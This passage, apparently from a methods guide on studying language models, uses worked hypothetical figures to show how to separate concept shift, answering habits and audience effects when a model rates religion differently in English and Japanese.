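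Model C gives religion 6.5 in English and 3.5 in Japanese. The new translations raise the Japanese figure to 3.6. In Japanese, the model gives only 5.0 to the opposite statement, that religion is bad for society. Reversing that answer leaves it at 5.0 (10 − 5.0), and averaging this with 3.6 gives 4.3. In English, the opposite statement also gives 6.5 after reversal, so the gap narrows to 2.2. Using full sentences doesn't change the gap, because the answers are numbers, with no opening "yes" to misread.

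Model C's anchors are statements about public libraries, sport and tourism. The model is 0.4 points more critical of these in Japanese too, and subtracting that leaves a gap of 1.8. Telling the model that the reader lives in Osaka reduces the gap to 1.5, which suggests a little adaptation. There are no names to add.

Finally, the researchers replace "religion" and *shūkyō* with "visiting shrines, temples, churches or mosques and taking part in ceremonies there". The gap falls to 0.3 points, no larger than the gap between two English wordings. Concept shift therefore seems to account for 1.2 of the original 3.0 points, more than any other cause. The researchers can check this with a second description, "belonging to an organised group and professing its creed". If *shūkyō* suggests that kind of religion, model C should rate this description lower than the first in both languages.

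### Results that would stay ambiguous

If adding the English name closes the gap, that doesn't necessarily mean retrieval had failed. Suppose model A said "Paris" on nearly every Korean run until the researchers added the English name, and "Warsaw" on nearly every run afterwards. It might have a false belief tied to the Korean name, like Pierre with his two names for London. Failed retrieval would be more likely if the earlier answers had varied from run to run.

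Stating the audience controls only for the reader. A model prompted in Korean may also write as a Korean writer would, regardless of who is reading. Won and Hu found that, for personal advice, telling a model in English to take on that role doesn't reproduce this well. So a gap that remains after the fifth step could still come from a role that the prompt language brings out.

Replacing a word with a description may also close the gap between answers even if the word means the same in both languages. The description makes the question more specific, and specific questions may get more similar answers whatever caused the difference. For example, Model C might have different beliefs about religion as a whole in the two languages but the same belief about ceremonies. To check how much specificity matters, researchers could replace an undisputed word with an equally long description. They may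 not find a description for a basic moral word such as "wrong".

As in human surveys, the anchors cannot distinguish a habit of answering more critically from a lower opinion of every anchor topic. Model C was 0.4 points more critical of libraries, sport and tourism in Japanese, and the calculation subtracted this difference as a habit. If Japanese text instead taught the model a lower opinion of all three, the subtraction removed part of a real difference in its stated beliefs.

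A small gap can be ambiguous too. If a model's answers stay near the midpoint in both languages under every wording, it may have one moderate opinion or none. If a large gap remains after all seven steps on a question of opinion, researchers have fewer further conclusions to test than they did about Curie's childhood. They could look at decisions instead, for example whether model C is less likely in Japanese to recommend public money for repairing a shrine. If it is, that supports the explanation that the model has a different opinion in each language, though the decision may depend on its views about public spending as well as religion.
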